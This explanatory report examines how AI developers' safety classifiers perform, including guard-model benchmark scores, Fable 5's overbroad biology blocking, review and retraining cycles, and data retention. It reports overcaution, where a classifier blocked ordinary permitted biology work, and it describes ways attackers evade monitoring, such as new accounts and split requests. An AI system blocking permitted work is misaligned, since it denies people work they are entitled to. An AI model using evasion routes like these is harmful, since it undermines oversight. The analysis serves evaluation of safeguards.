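OpenAI can apply stricter blocking to an account that crosses its risk thresholds. Anthropic is considering "a range of account trust signals" for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as it tries to block fewer legitimate requests, but its help page doesn't explain what the signals are.

An account's history is useful evidence because an attacker usually has to ask many questions. But if a toxicologist's ordinary questions trigger flags, and those flags lower the account's threshold, the same questions will trigger even more false positives. The toxicologist can't easily challenge a trust score they can't see. Attackers can also escape a bad history by opening a new account or using someone else's.

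Judging accounts over time also requires keeping their conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it would not use the data for training or any other non-safety purpose, would log every time a person accessed it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Users also get some benefit, because the stored conversations can help reduce false positives.

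By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic was planning a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Until that system is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. This removes much of the privacy problem for them, but also the records that Anthropic said it needed to detect attacks spread over many requests.

#### Verified access

A company can also relax safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security teams. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs researchers and security teams to the two programs for advanced capabilities.

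OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is limited to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use before allowing more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Verification can establish that someone works in a laboratory, but not what they intend to do there. After the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. He died before trial, and a later scientific review questioned how strongly the laboratory evidence supported that conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker would probably have passed an employment check. Companies therefore still need to monitor the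 organisations they approve, and should probably keep the strongest safeguards in place even for them. A stolen password could also give an outsider a vetted researcher's access.

Verification programs also leave out people with legitimate questions and no suitable employer. On its help page, Anthropic invites applications from organisations, which is little help to the pharmacology student with a question about a figure or to an independent researcher. A start-up may qualify but be reluctant to describe unpublished work to Anthropic, which also designs potential drugs.

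Setting up these programs takes time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join its biology program within weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that enrolment had begun, but biology and chemistry researchers in general were still limited to Opus-class models. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic still said it expected to open enrolment for scientists soon.

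### The cost of blocking too much

The safeguards affected scientists first. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic promoted Fable 5's ability to help with drug discovery, and that AI researchers objected when they learned it would send biology and chemistry questions to an older model. A drug company that bought access because of the announcement could have found that it couldn't use the advertised abilities.

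Broad blocking also made it hard for outsiders to measure what Fable 5 could do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that several independent testers encountered the safeguards. When Opus 4.8 answered a flagged question in Fable 5's place, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

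Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable's score on the overall index was 75.14% with Opus's answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The overall index barely reflected Fable's many refusals on these science questions.

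Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions. It counted the Opus answers in Fable 5's score, and Fable 5 came first. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which tests long practical work. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without Opus, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5. With Opus answering the tasks Fable 5 refused, the pass rate across all tasks was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

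None of these scoring methods measures how the underlying model would have done on the blocked tasks. Counting refusals as failures may understate the model's ability, and accepting fallback answers counts another model's work as its own. Leaving out the blocked tasks changes the test, since the classifiers don't block tasks at random. A score that includes fallbacks is useful to a customer who wants to know how the product will perform, but Anthropic can change it by adjusting a threshold. It is less useful for independently judging how dangerous the underlying model is.

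The data-retention rule caused another gap in testing. ARC Prize Foundation keeps a set of abstract reasoning puzzles private so that developers can't train on them. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days. Turning off the biology and cybersecurity classifiers wouldn't have helped, because the foundation objected to the monitoring.

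Anthropic defends starting with a very broad biology classifier by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. The early release let people use the model for other work while the company refined the classifier. This argument is fairly strong for the programmers and office workers whose sessions almost never touched biology. Biologists could still use an Opus model, so delaying Fable for everyone would not have given them better answers in the meantime.

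The argument is weaker for blocks that remain after the initial rush to launch. Anthropic continued to block professional biology after retraining the classifier, citing the risk of misuse. Launching earlier also helped Anthropic's business, while the scientists bore much of the burden. Opening the verification program on launch day would have spread that burden more fairly, although it might have delayed the launch.

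## Measured accuracy on self-harm, hate speech and sexual content

To choose a threshold, a developer needs to know how often a classifier misses harm and how often it flags harmless text. Published tests often combine the two in one number, F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A classifier with 50% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60, which most papers write as 60. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 18.

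F1 does not count harmless text that the classifier correctly lets through, so it depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. A program that flagged everything would score 67 on a set that was half harmful and 2 on one that was 1% harmful.

### Scores on chatbot replies

Kavumba and colleagues compared their guard model, StreamGuard, with existing ones on six English collections of chatbot replies. They copied the older models' scores from published results, and the figures match those in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, so the two papers provide only one set of measurements for those models. Both papers come from developers of competing guard models.

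| Test set (F1) | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | ShieldGemma-9B | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.3 | 86.3 | 60.4 | 87.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 42.5 | 64.2 | 44.2 | 70.5 |
| BeaverTails | 68.6 | 84.4 | 62.4 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 88.9 | 94.7 | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 63.7 | 83.2 | 70.8 | 86.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 66.4 | 75.4 | 49.9 | 78.9 |
| Average | 68.9 | 81.4 | 62.3 | 83.6 |

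Llama Guard 4's scores range from 42.5 to 88.9, so its average poorly predicts its performance in any particular product. SafeRLHF is difficult for all the models in the comparison, and none scored above 70.5.

### Why the scores vary so much

Scores vary partly because the test sets differ in size and in their share of harmful items. *SafeRoute* (2025), a paper on choosing between guard models to save computing power, counts 273 harmful and 329 safe items in HarmBench, and 282 harmful and 1,407 safe items in WildGuard's test set. A classifier that caught 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones would be equally accurate on both sets, but its F1 score would be 89 on HarmBench and 75 on WildGuard's. Flagging everything in HarmBench would score 62, slightly more than ShieldGemma-9B got. XSTest has only 78 harmful items, so one extra miss lowers recall by 1.3 points.

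Policies also differ between guard models and test sets, so a model that follows its own policy perfectly will still lose points wherever the two policies conflict. *PolyGuard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises guard-model benchmarks for using ad hoc lists of risks that are not grounded in standardised safety policies.

This problem seems smaller for replies than for prompts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, switching the largest model between strict and loose mode changes its F1 by up to 15.4 points on the seven datasets in the main English prompt test, but by at most 6.3 on the seven in the English reply test. The Qwen team suspects that dataset builders disagree about borderline prompts because some expect the chatbot to answer them safely and others want them blocked before it answers. Judging a reply involves less guesswork because the chatbot's answer is already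 visible.

Labels contain mistakes too. *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark by Hu, had two strong language models relabel 150 items from six datasets. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For balanced data, that means each model disagreed with roughly 6% of the labels. If the models were right about those, a perfect classifier would match only about 94% of the original labels.

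Guard models may also do better on test sets that resemble their training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists WildGuard's training data as the 86,759 examples of WildGuardTrain, the companion to WildGuardTest. But WildGuard leads Llama Guard 4 by 9 points on WildGuardTest and by 12.5 on average, so similarity to its training data can't explain much of the lead.

Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the training portions of three of the six reply datasets they tested it on. The largest StreamGuard beat the largest Qwen3Guard streaming model in strict mode by an average of 1.1 points on those three datasets and 1.8 on the others. The smaller lead on the first three is evidence against a large benefit from training on the same datasets. That evidence is weak because SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard's lead was largest, comes from many of the same researchers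 as BeaverTails, one of StreamGuard's training sources.

### Recall for each kind of harm

The six reply datasets mix self-harm, hate speech and sexual content with violence, fraud and other harms, and the F1 scores cover all of these harms together. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports each harm separately. The three researchers, who work at the AI company Domyn, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts from four public datasets. They tested the models as prompt filters, so their results are only an indirect guide to output classifiers.

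| Recall | Self-harm | Hate speech | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 97.7% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| WildGuard | 96.0% | 81.1% | 72.9% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 93.1% | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 96.0% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81.5% | 32.8% | 29.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 61.3% | 34.1% | 26.8% |
| MetaHateBERT | 4.6% | 20.2% | 11.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 78% | 62% | 59% |

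The choice of texts may explain why self-harm looks like the easiest of the three categories to detect. All 173 self-harm texts come from BeaverTails, on which most of the guard models did well overall. The hate and sexual categories also include texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text fragments on which the better guard models did much worse. The self-harm sample is also small. Qwen3Guard missed four of the 173 texts, which is consistent with a true recall of about 94% to 99%.

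The benchmark is even less informative about false positives. All of its harmless texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, so it has no matching set of harmless ones about suicide or sexual health. It can't be used to measure how often a guard model would flag a helpline leaflet or an explanation of contraception.

Harsh and colleagues rank the guard models by recall because they consider misses worse than false positives. But a program that flagged every text would rank first with 100% recall, and its F1 of 70.7 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 models. Qwen3Guard came first with an overall recall of 84.0%, but it also flagged 46% of the harmless texts. The researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Without that, its recall would have been 46.8%, which would have put it tenth.

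Some of those false positives probably come from the labels. For RealToxicityPrompts, the researchers labelled a text unsafe if Perspective, an automatic comment-scoring service, gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. When they raised this cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share of the whole benchmark fell from 90.6% to about 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8%, although its answers did not change.

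Llama Guard 4 missed far more of the harms that the researchers class as implicit than of the explicit ones, and they suggest that it relies on keywords more than meaning. But it also missed 88% of the profanity, which a keyword filter would catch easily. A simpler explanation for the profanity result is that Meta's list of hazards doesn't include profanity. The list does include hate speech, and Llama Guard 4 still missed two-thirds of it, though Perspective's definition of hate may be broader than Meta's.

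The low scores of gpt-oss-safeguard partly reflect the policies that the researchers wrote for it, since it applies whatever policy it receives. This does not explain MetaHateBERT's poor performance on hate speech, the only category its developers built it to detect.

### Which mistakes a classifier makes

Two classifiers with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes. Hu tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models on about 200 items from each of seven datasets, split roughly evenly between harmful and harmless. Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

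The dedicated guard models produced fewer false positives than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their developers list. This is a good reason to read a guard model's policy before its benchmark scores.

The general-purpose models were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 74%. Hu rescaled each model's scores with a single fitted number, which reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The rescaling changed none of the decisions, but it would help a developer who wanted to treat the scores as probabilities.

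Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also separates the two errors. The company ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models were among those compared, but says it conducted the analysis independently. The test used 7,232 prompts and left the chatbot's reply blank, so it didn't measure output classification either. The report concludes that no guard model is best for every product. A clinical tool may need high recall on its own subject, while a creative-writing tool has more reason to avoid false positives.

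### Hate speech: dialect, reclaimed words and language

An average score can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group of speakers. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English. The human labels were part of the cause. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew attention to its dialect.

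That work predates guard models, and the size of the effect may have changed since. But labellers' misunderstandings can carry over to any classifier trained on their labels, and to any test that uses them. Sap and colleagues gave examples of harmless African American English phrases that Perspective scored as toxic. If a benchmark labelled by Perspective includes such a phrase, it will count a miss against a guard model that correctly passes it. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues therefore can't show whether a guard model is fair to speakers of a dialect, and might give a lower score to one that is.

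Reclaimed slurs cause a related error. In 2024, Rebecca Dorn and colleagues asked language models to judge posts containing slurs for LGBTQ people. The models did worst on posts that appeared to come from members of the group the slur targets, with an F1 score of at most 24 out of 100. A slur is strong evidence of hate in most text, so a classifier needs equally strong evidence about the speaker to label a post as not hateful, and short posts rarely contain any.

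Models can also miss hateful text that contains no slurs. In one example from Hu, OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that excluded a group. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless remark that someone had made about themselves in another of Hu's examples.

Differences between languages are easier to measure. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for toxic prompts in 40 languages and for chatbot replies in 17. "Other languages" in the table means the average for the languages the report doesn't list separately, 30 for prompts and 8 for replies.

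| Guard model (F1) | Text | English | Arabic | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Prompts | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompts | 37.6 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Prompts | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| WildGuard | Replies | 74.5 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Replies | 66.4 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Replies | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

WildGuard was slightly better than Qwen3Guard on toxic prompts in English but nearly useless in Arabic. A company that tested only in English could choose WildGuard and leave its Arabic-speaking users with almost no protection. Based on Qwen3Guard's results, training on many languages can close most of this gap, but Qwen3Guard's advantage depends on its mode. In loose mode, its score on toxic prompts fell from 74.8 in English to 43.5 in Arabic. Scores for the remaining languages are averaged, so readers can't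 tell which languages do worst, though they are probably the ones with the least training data.

### Indirect self-harm language and harmless sexual content

A classifier can achieve high recall on a standard self-harm test and still miss indirect language. BeaverTails consists largely of prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, whereas people in distress may hint, joke or use a substitute word such as "unalive", which spread on social media partly because users believed platforms suppressed posts containing "suicide". A classifier trained before such a word became common may not recognise it, and by the time its developers add the word, users may have switched to another.

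Hints of risk are harder to detect than substitute words because no list can cover them all. OpenAI reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on test conversations with implicit signs of risk, but those tests measure whether the chatbot itself detects the risk and responds safely. A separate classifier that read only the latest reply would have much less context.

The typical false positive for sexual content is a text that mentions sex or sexuality for an ordinary reason. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a word-list filter that Google researchers had used to clean a large collection of web pages for training language models. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In samples of the removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

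Current guard models process the whole text, so they should be more accurate than a word list. How much more accurate depends on the policy as well as the model. Under a definition as broad as Qwen's, a classifier that flagged a teenager's question about sexual health could be applying the policy correctly.

A good test of a sexual-content classifier would include advice on contraception, accounts of medical examinations and questions about coming out, and report the false-positive rate for each. It could also change only the sexual orientation in a question and compare the scores. If a question about a first date got a higher score when both people were women, the developer would have found a bias that overall F1 is very unlikely to reveal.

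### OpenAI's tests of models without their filters

OpenAI publishes a different measurement for these harms, the rate at which its models write prohibited content with no classifier to stop them. It built one set of tests, called Production Benchmarks, around difficult cases from real use in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers. The scores show the share of replies that broke no rule. Sol, Terra and Luna are the three GPT-5.6 models.

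| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sexual | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

On these cases, Sol broke the policy on self-harm in 5.5% of replies, on hate in 1.8%, on sexual content in 5.2% and on sexual content involving minors in 2.7%. A classifier would have to catch those replies. Progress has been uneven, since all three GPT-5.6 models did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.4. Terra, a cheaper model, did at least as well as Sol in all four categories.

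A guard model's recall on public datasets may not apply to the harmful replies that a well-trained model still produces. Those replies are more likely to be ambiguous, heavily disguised or harmful only in context, which may also make them hard for a classifier to catch. It would therefore be risky to multiply Sol's 5.5% failure rate by a guard model's 2.3% miss rate and conclude that only about one hard case in 800 would get through.

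Results on the hard cases are also a poor guide to ordinary use, which OpenAI simulates using past ChatGPT conversations. The simulations predicted that 0.07% of Sol's replies would contain prohibited sexual content, compared with 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and that 0.02% would be prohibited replies about mental health, compared with 0.03% for GPT-5.5. For sexual content, Sol's failure rate on the hard cases is about 74 times its predicted rate in ordinary conversations.

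OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with GPT-5.5's real conversations. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer harms. That is accurate enough to spot a large change before release. But OpenAI found statistically significant changes only for sexual content and mental health. It used a loose standard (a 10% significance level with no correction for testing many categories), so one of the two could be due to chance.

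The method has two limitations that matter for self-harm. The new model writes only the final reply, so the simulation can't show how it would have affected a long conversation. OpenAI also uses only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide may be more likely than average to refuse that permission.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's safety evaluations for harmful requests, again tested without classifiers. It also refused harmless requests and added judgmental warnings less often. For users under 18, it improved in all six categories tested, including self-harm and sexual content. Astra should produce less harmful text for a classifier to catch than Sol.

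### The missing figure: recall in real use

None of these benchmarks and system cards reports the share of harmful replies about self-harm, hate or sex that a company's classifiers catch in real use. OpenAI has published recall for its biology and cybersecurity monitors, but only on hard test cases, and its tests for self-harm, hate and sexual content don't include the classifiers.

Measuring recall in real use would take a lot of reviewing, because a company has to search the replies its classifier didn't flag to count the misses. If 20 in every 100,000 replies break the mental-health rules, a random sample would need about 500,000 replies to contain 100 violations. Even then, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

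Sampling more heavily from replies with fairly high scores would reduce the labelling work, but it could miss harmful replies that the classifier scored very low. Language models could do most of the labelling, but people would still need to check a sample of it, which means reading some users' most private conversations. A company could use conversations from users who had consented and publish the recall for each harm with its margin of error. Outsiders could then judge the filter itself instead of inferring its quality from tests of other models.

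## Human review, appeals and retraining

A company has to keep checking its classifier after launch because the traffic changes. Users bring up new subjects, attackers try new phrasings, and the company replaces the chatbot with a newer one. In the usual cycle, the company samples exchanges and has people or language models judge them. It then corrects wrong labels, revises the policy if necessary, retrains the classifier and tests it before release.

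### What flagged cases can't reveal

Reviewers naturally start with the flagged exchanges, which the classifier has already picked out. Checking these measures precision but not recall.

Reviewing only flagged exchanges can't show how many harmful ones a classifier missed, so it can't measure recall. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 1 million exchanges, and reviewers confirm 600 of the flags. If it missed 50 harmful exchanges, its recall is 600/650, or 92%. If it missed 5,000, its recall is 600/5,600, or 11%.

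To estimate how many harmful exchanges the classifier missed, reviewers have to read some of the 999,000 unflagged ones. If they read a random 10,000 and find two harmful ones, they can estimate that the classifier missed about 200 in total, which gives a recall of 75%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 misses to about 720, so recall could be anywhere from 45% to 96%.

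Retraining on flagged cases alone can also make a classifier too lenient. Reviewers can find only false positives among those cases, so every correction pushes scores down. Users' complaints have the same bias, because a biologist whose question gets blocked may report the mistake, but someone who gets help with a weapon won't.

In May 2025, Anthropic planned to look for jailbreaks with more powerful offline classifiers, which can take longer because no user is waiting. By February 2026, it had given this work a lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough".

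Anthropic later had to search a large amount of unflagged traffic because of a mistake it had made. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biology classifiers didn't run for eleven months, until April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

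Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have been dual use.

This is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 reliably spots harm. The Next Web mentions no human check of the transcripts the model passed.

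Anthropic's routine checks hadn't exposed the problem. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to those of Amazon and Google, to confirm that the classifiers block the same content on each. In its February risk report, published while the filters were still off, it didn't consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

### From a mistake to a new version

When reviewers find a wrong decision, they have to work out whether the classifier misapplied the policy or the policy is wrong. If the policy allows questions about blood tests and the classifier blocked one, they can correct the label and add the example to the training data. If the policy restricts such questions, the classifier did what it was trained to do, so the company has to change the policy and relabel or regenerate every affected example.

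Developers should keep some of the reviewed mistakes out of the training data and use them to test the retrained classifier. A classifier trained on those examples might classify them correctly only because it has memorised them.

A retrained weapons classifier also has to withstand new attacks. Before a significant change to the classifier, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find a way past the new version. In February 2026 the company admitted that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned about privately was taking longer than it had hoped.

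#### The silent trial

In a shadow deployment, such as Anthropic's trial of its probe-based system, the new classifier scores live traffic while the old one still makes every decision. This lets the company compare the two on the same exchanges without affecting users. The table shows a hypothetical trial on 1 million exchanges.

| Old classifier | New classifier | Exchanges | Harmful, according to reviewers |
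|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 400 | Not reviewed |
| Flags | Passes | 600 | 10 |
| Passes | Flags | 100 | 30 |
| Passes | Passes | 998,900 | Not reviewed |

Reviewers need to read only the 700 exchanges on which the classifiers disagree. The new classifier catches 30 harmful exchanges that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught, a net gain of 20. It also removes 590 false positives and adds 70. Measuring a change in missed harm takes much less review than measuring recall, because the company doesn't need to find out how many harmful exchanges both classifiers missed.

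A silent trial can't test the new classifier on replies to prompts that the old classifier blocks, because the chatbot never writes those replies. It also can't show how attackers would adapt once the new classifier starts blocking them.

After the trial, the company can move users to the new version in stages and keep the old one ready in case it has to roll back. A rollback lets users retry requests that the new version wrongly blocked, but it can't undo harmful answers that the new version let through. A company that is loosening a classifier therefore has more reason to start with a small share of traffic.

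### Claude Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 went through a cycle of review and retraining in about two months. Anthropic suspended the model for part of that time. At launch on June 9, 2026, the classifier blocked almost all biology content.

The launch version of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier frustrated many people. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes benign requests that triggered the classifier and sessions that stopped mid-task. Jokes about the overblocking, including one observer's that Fable still wouldn't explain how babies are made, continued after the August update.

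Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. After retraining, it checked that the classifier still responded to harmful and dual-use research. The new version reached Claude's apps and Anthropic's developer platform on August 6, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services were to follow.

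The update shrank the safety margin, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5 because Anthropic counts them as dual use.

Anthropic has described the 85% improvement in two ways. In August, it said biology-related fallbacks had dropped by 85% across its products. In September, when it released Fable 5.1, it said the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

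These are different claims. If 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions and 200 came from research, an 85% drop in the elementary ones alone would leave 120 + 200 = 320 fallbacks, an overall drop of 68%. Both claims could still be roughly true if very few fallbacks came from research, or if research fallbacks also fell. In either case, a toxicologist may have noticed little change.

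Anthropic didn't publish how the update changed the share of harmful requests the classifier misses. It said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which allows for exceptions. If the old version missed 1% of harmful requests and the new one missed 3%, three times as many would reach Fable, and the 85% figure would be the same.

Some increase in misses would be unsurprising, since a narrower safety margin makes it easier for disguised requests to get through. But better training data could also have reduced misses. Anthropic could find out by reviewing the requests that the June version would block and the August version passes. It may well have done this privately. Attackers would learn very little from the published result, because a percentage doesn't reveal which requests get through.

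The restrictions on professional biology have stayed in place through two more releases, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. By September, Anthropic included biology among the areas with its lowest false-positive rates, though it had blocked the subject almost entirely in June. However, Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the content falls outside what the classifier is meant to block, so the rate excludes a vaccine researcher's legitimate question if it was flagged as dual use.

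### The nuclear classifier

A private company can't write the whole policy on nuclear weapons by itself, because some of the information needed to decide what is dangerous is classified. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and with the department's laboratories.

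NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

The NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic data. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, ran the classifier on them and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

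In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the test prompts must therefore have been harmful, since missing 5.2% of them made 3.8% of all labels wrong. The share is far lower in real traffic, where very few conversations concern nuclear technology and most of those are presumably harmless.

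The perfect score on harmless prompts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Zero errors on 80 prompts is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of almost 4%.

The classifier produced false positives when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but real conversations often fell in between.

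Anthropic corrected these errors with hierarchical summarisation, in which a language model summarises many flagged conversations together. A single question about uranium enrichment may look worrying, but if fifty arrive in the same week as a related news story, they look like public interest in the story. Retraining the classifier might not have worked as well, because it assesses only one conversation at a time.

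The live trial also included an unplanned test of recall. Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent worrying prompts, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than a test designed by the classifier's developers, but the prompts were overt and Anthropic gave no count. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic but hasn't published its precision or recall on that traffic.

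### Who can read a conversation, and for how long

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags a conversation. A log records each access, and reviewers can't alter or suppress it.

Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days, or longer if its systems have flagged them or the law requires it. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days is the minimum, and a safety investigation can extend it. The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Ordinary users of Claude's apps noticed no difference, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

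Reviewers who handle suicide risk face a more urgent task, since the person in danger may need help within minutes.

#### Privacy against detection

Many of the affected organisations objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that using one of these models overrode a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain reports of patients' side effects. Those clients and patients never agreed to let Anthropic store this information. Any stored copy can also leak or become evidence in a lawsuit.

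Anthropic justifies retaining exchanges by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may try hundreds of versions of a forbidden question or divide a project between several accounts. Someone using a company's stolen password may send requests that look ordinary individually but are unlike anything the company normally sends. A system that discards each exchange after checking it can't make these comparisons.

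This is a good argument for keeping data for some time, but it doesn't show that the period should be 30 days. Anthropic described the kinds of attack that stored data can reveal, but didn't say how many it had caught this way. It had also lowered the priority of offline monitoring only four months before introducing the rule. The two decisions may be consistent, since Fable 5 was a much more capable model and the rule covered cyberattacks as well as biology. Still, the earlier experience with offline monitoring is a reason to ask for those figures.

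Anthropic replaced its data retention requirement in less than three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new arrangement, in which automated systems still analyse a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, but the traffic is stored in the customer's own cloud account. Any alert goes to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that, a month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retaining customers' prompts.

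The new arrangement removes much of the privacy objection while keeping the ability to compare requests. It also moves work to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company now has to staff its own alert queue. A bank's security team probably understands its colleagues' work better than an outside reviewer would. But if the people running an organisation are misusing the model, the alert goes to them. Anthropic may also learn less from false positives if customers dismiss them without reporting back.

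Individual subscribers haven't been offered the same choice. They may well tell Claude things as private as a bank's files, but they have no cloud account for storing the logs and no security team to read them.

### Appealing a ban

Users can easily challenge a blocked reply by reporting it or rephrasing the question. A ban is more serious, and the reviewer of an appeal may have to decide whether to believe the user's explanation of their work.

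In May 2026, a biology classifier flagged a request to write a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Human investigators have more time and context than any classifier, but Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't tell whether the research it had found was legitimate, and it shut the work down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company used what it learned from such investigations to strengthen its safeguards.

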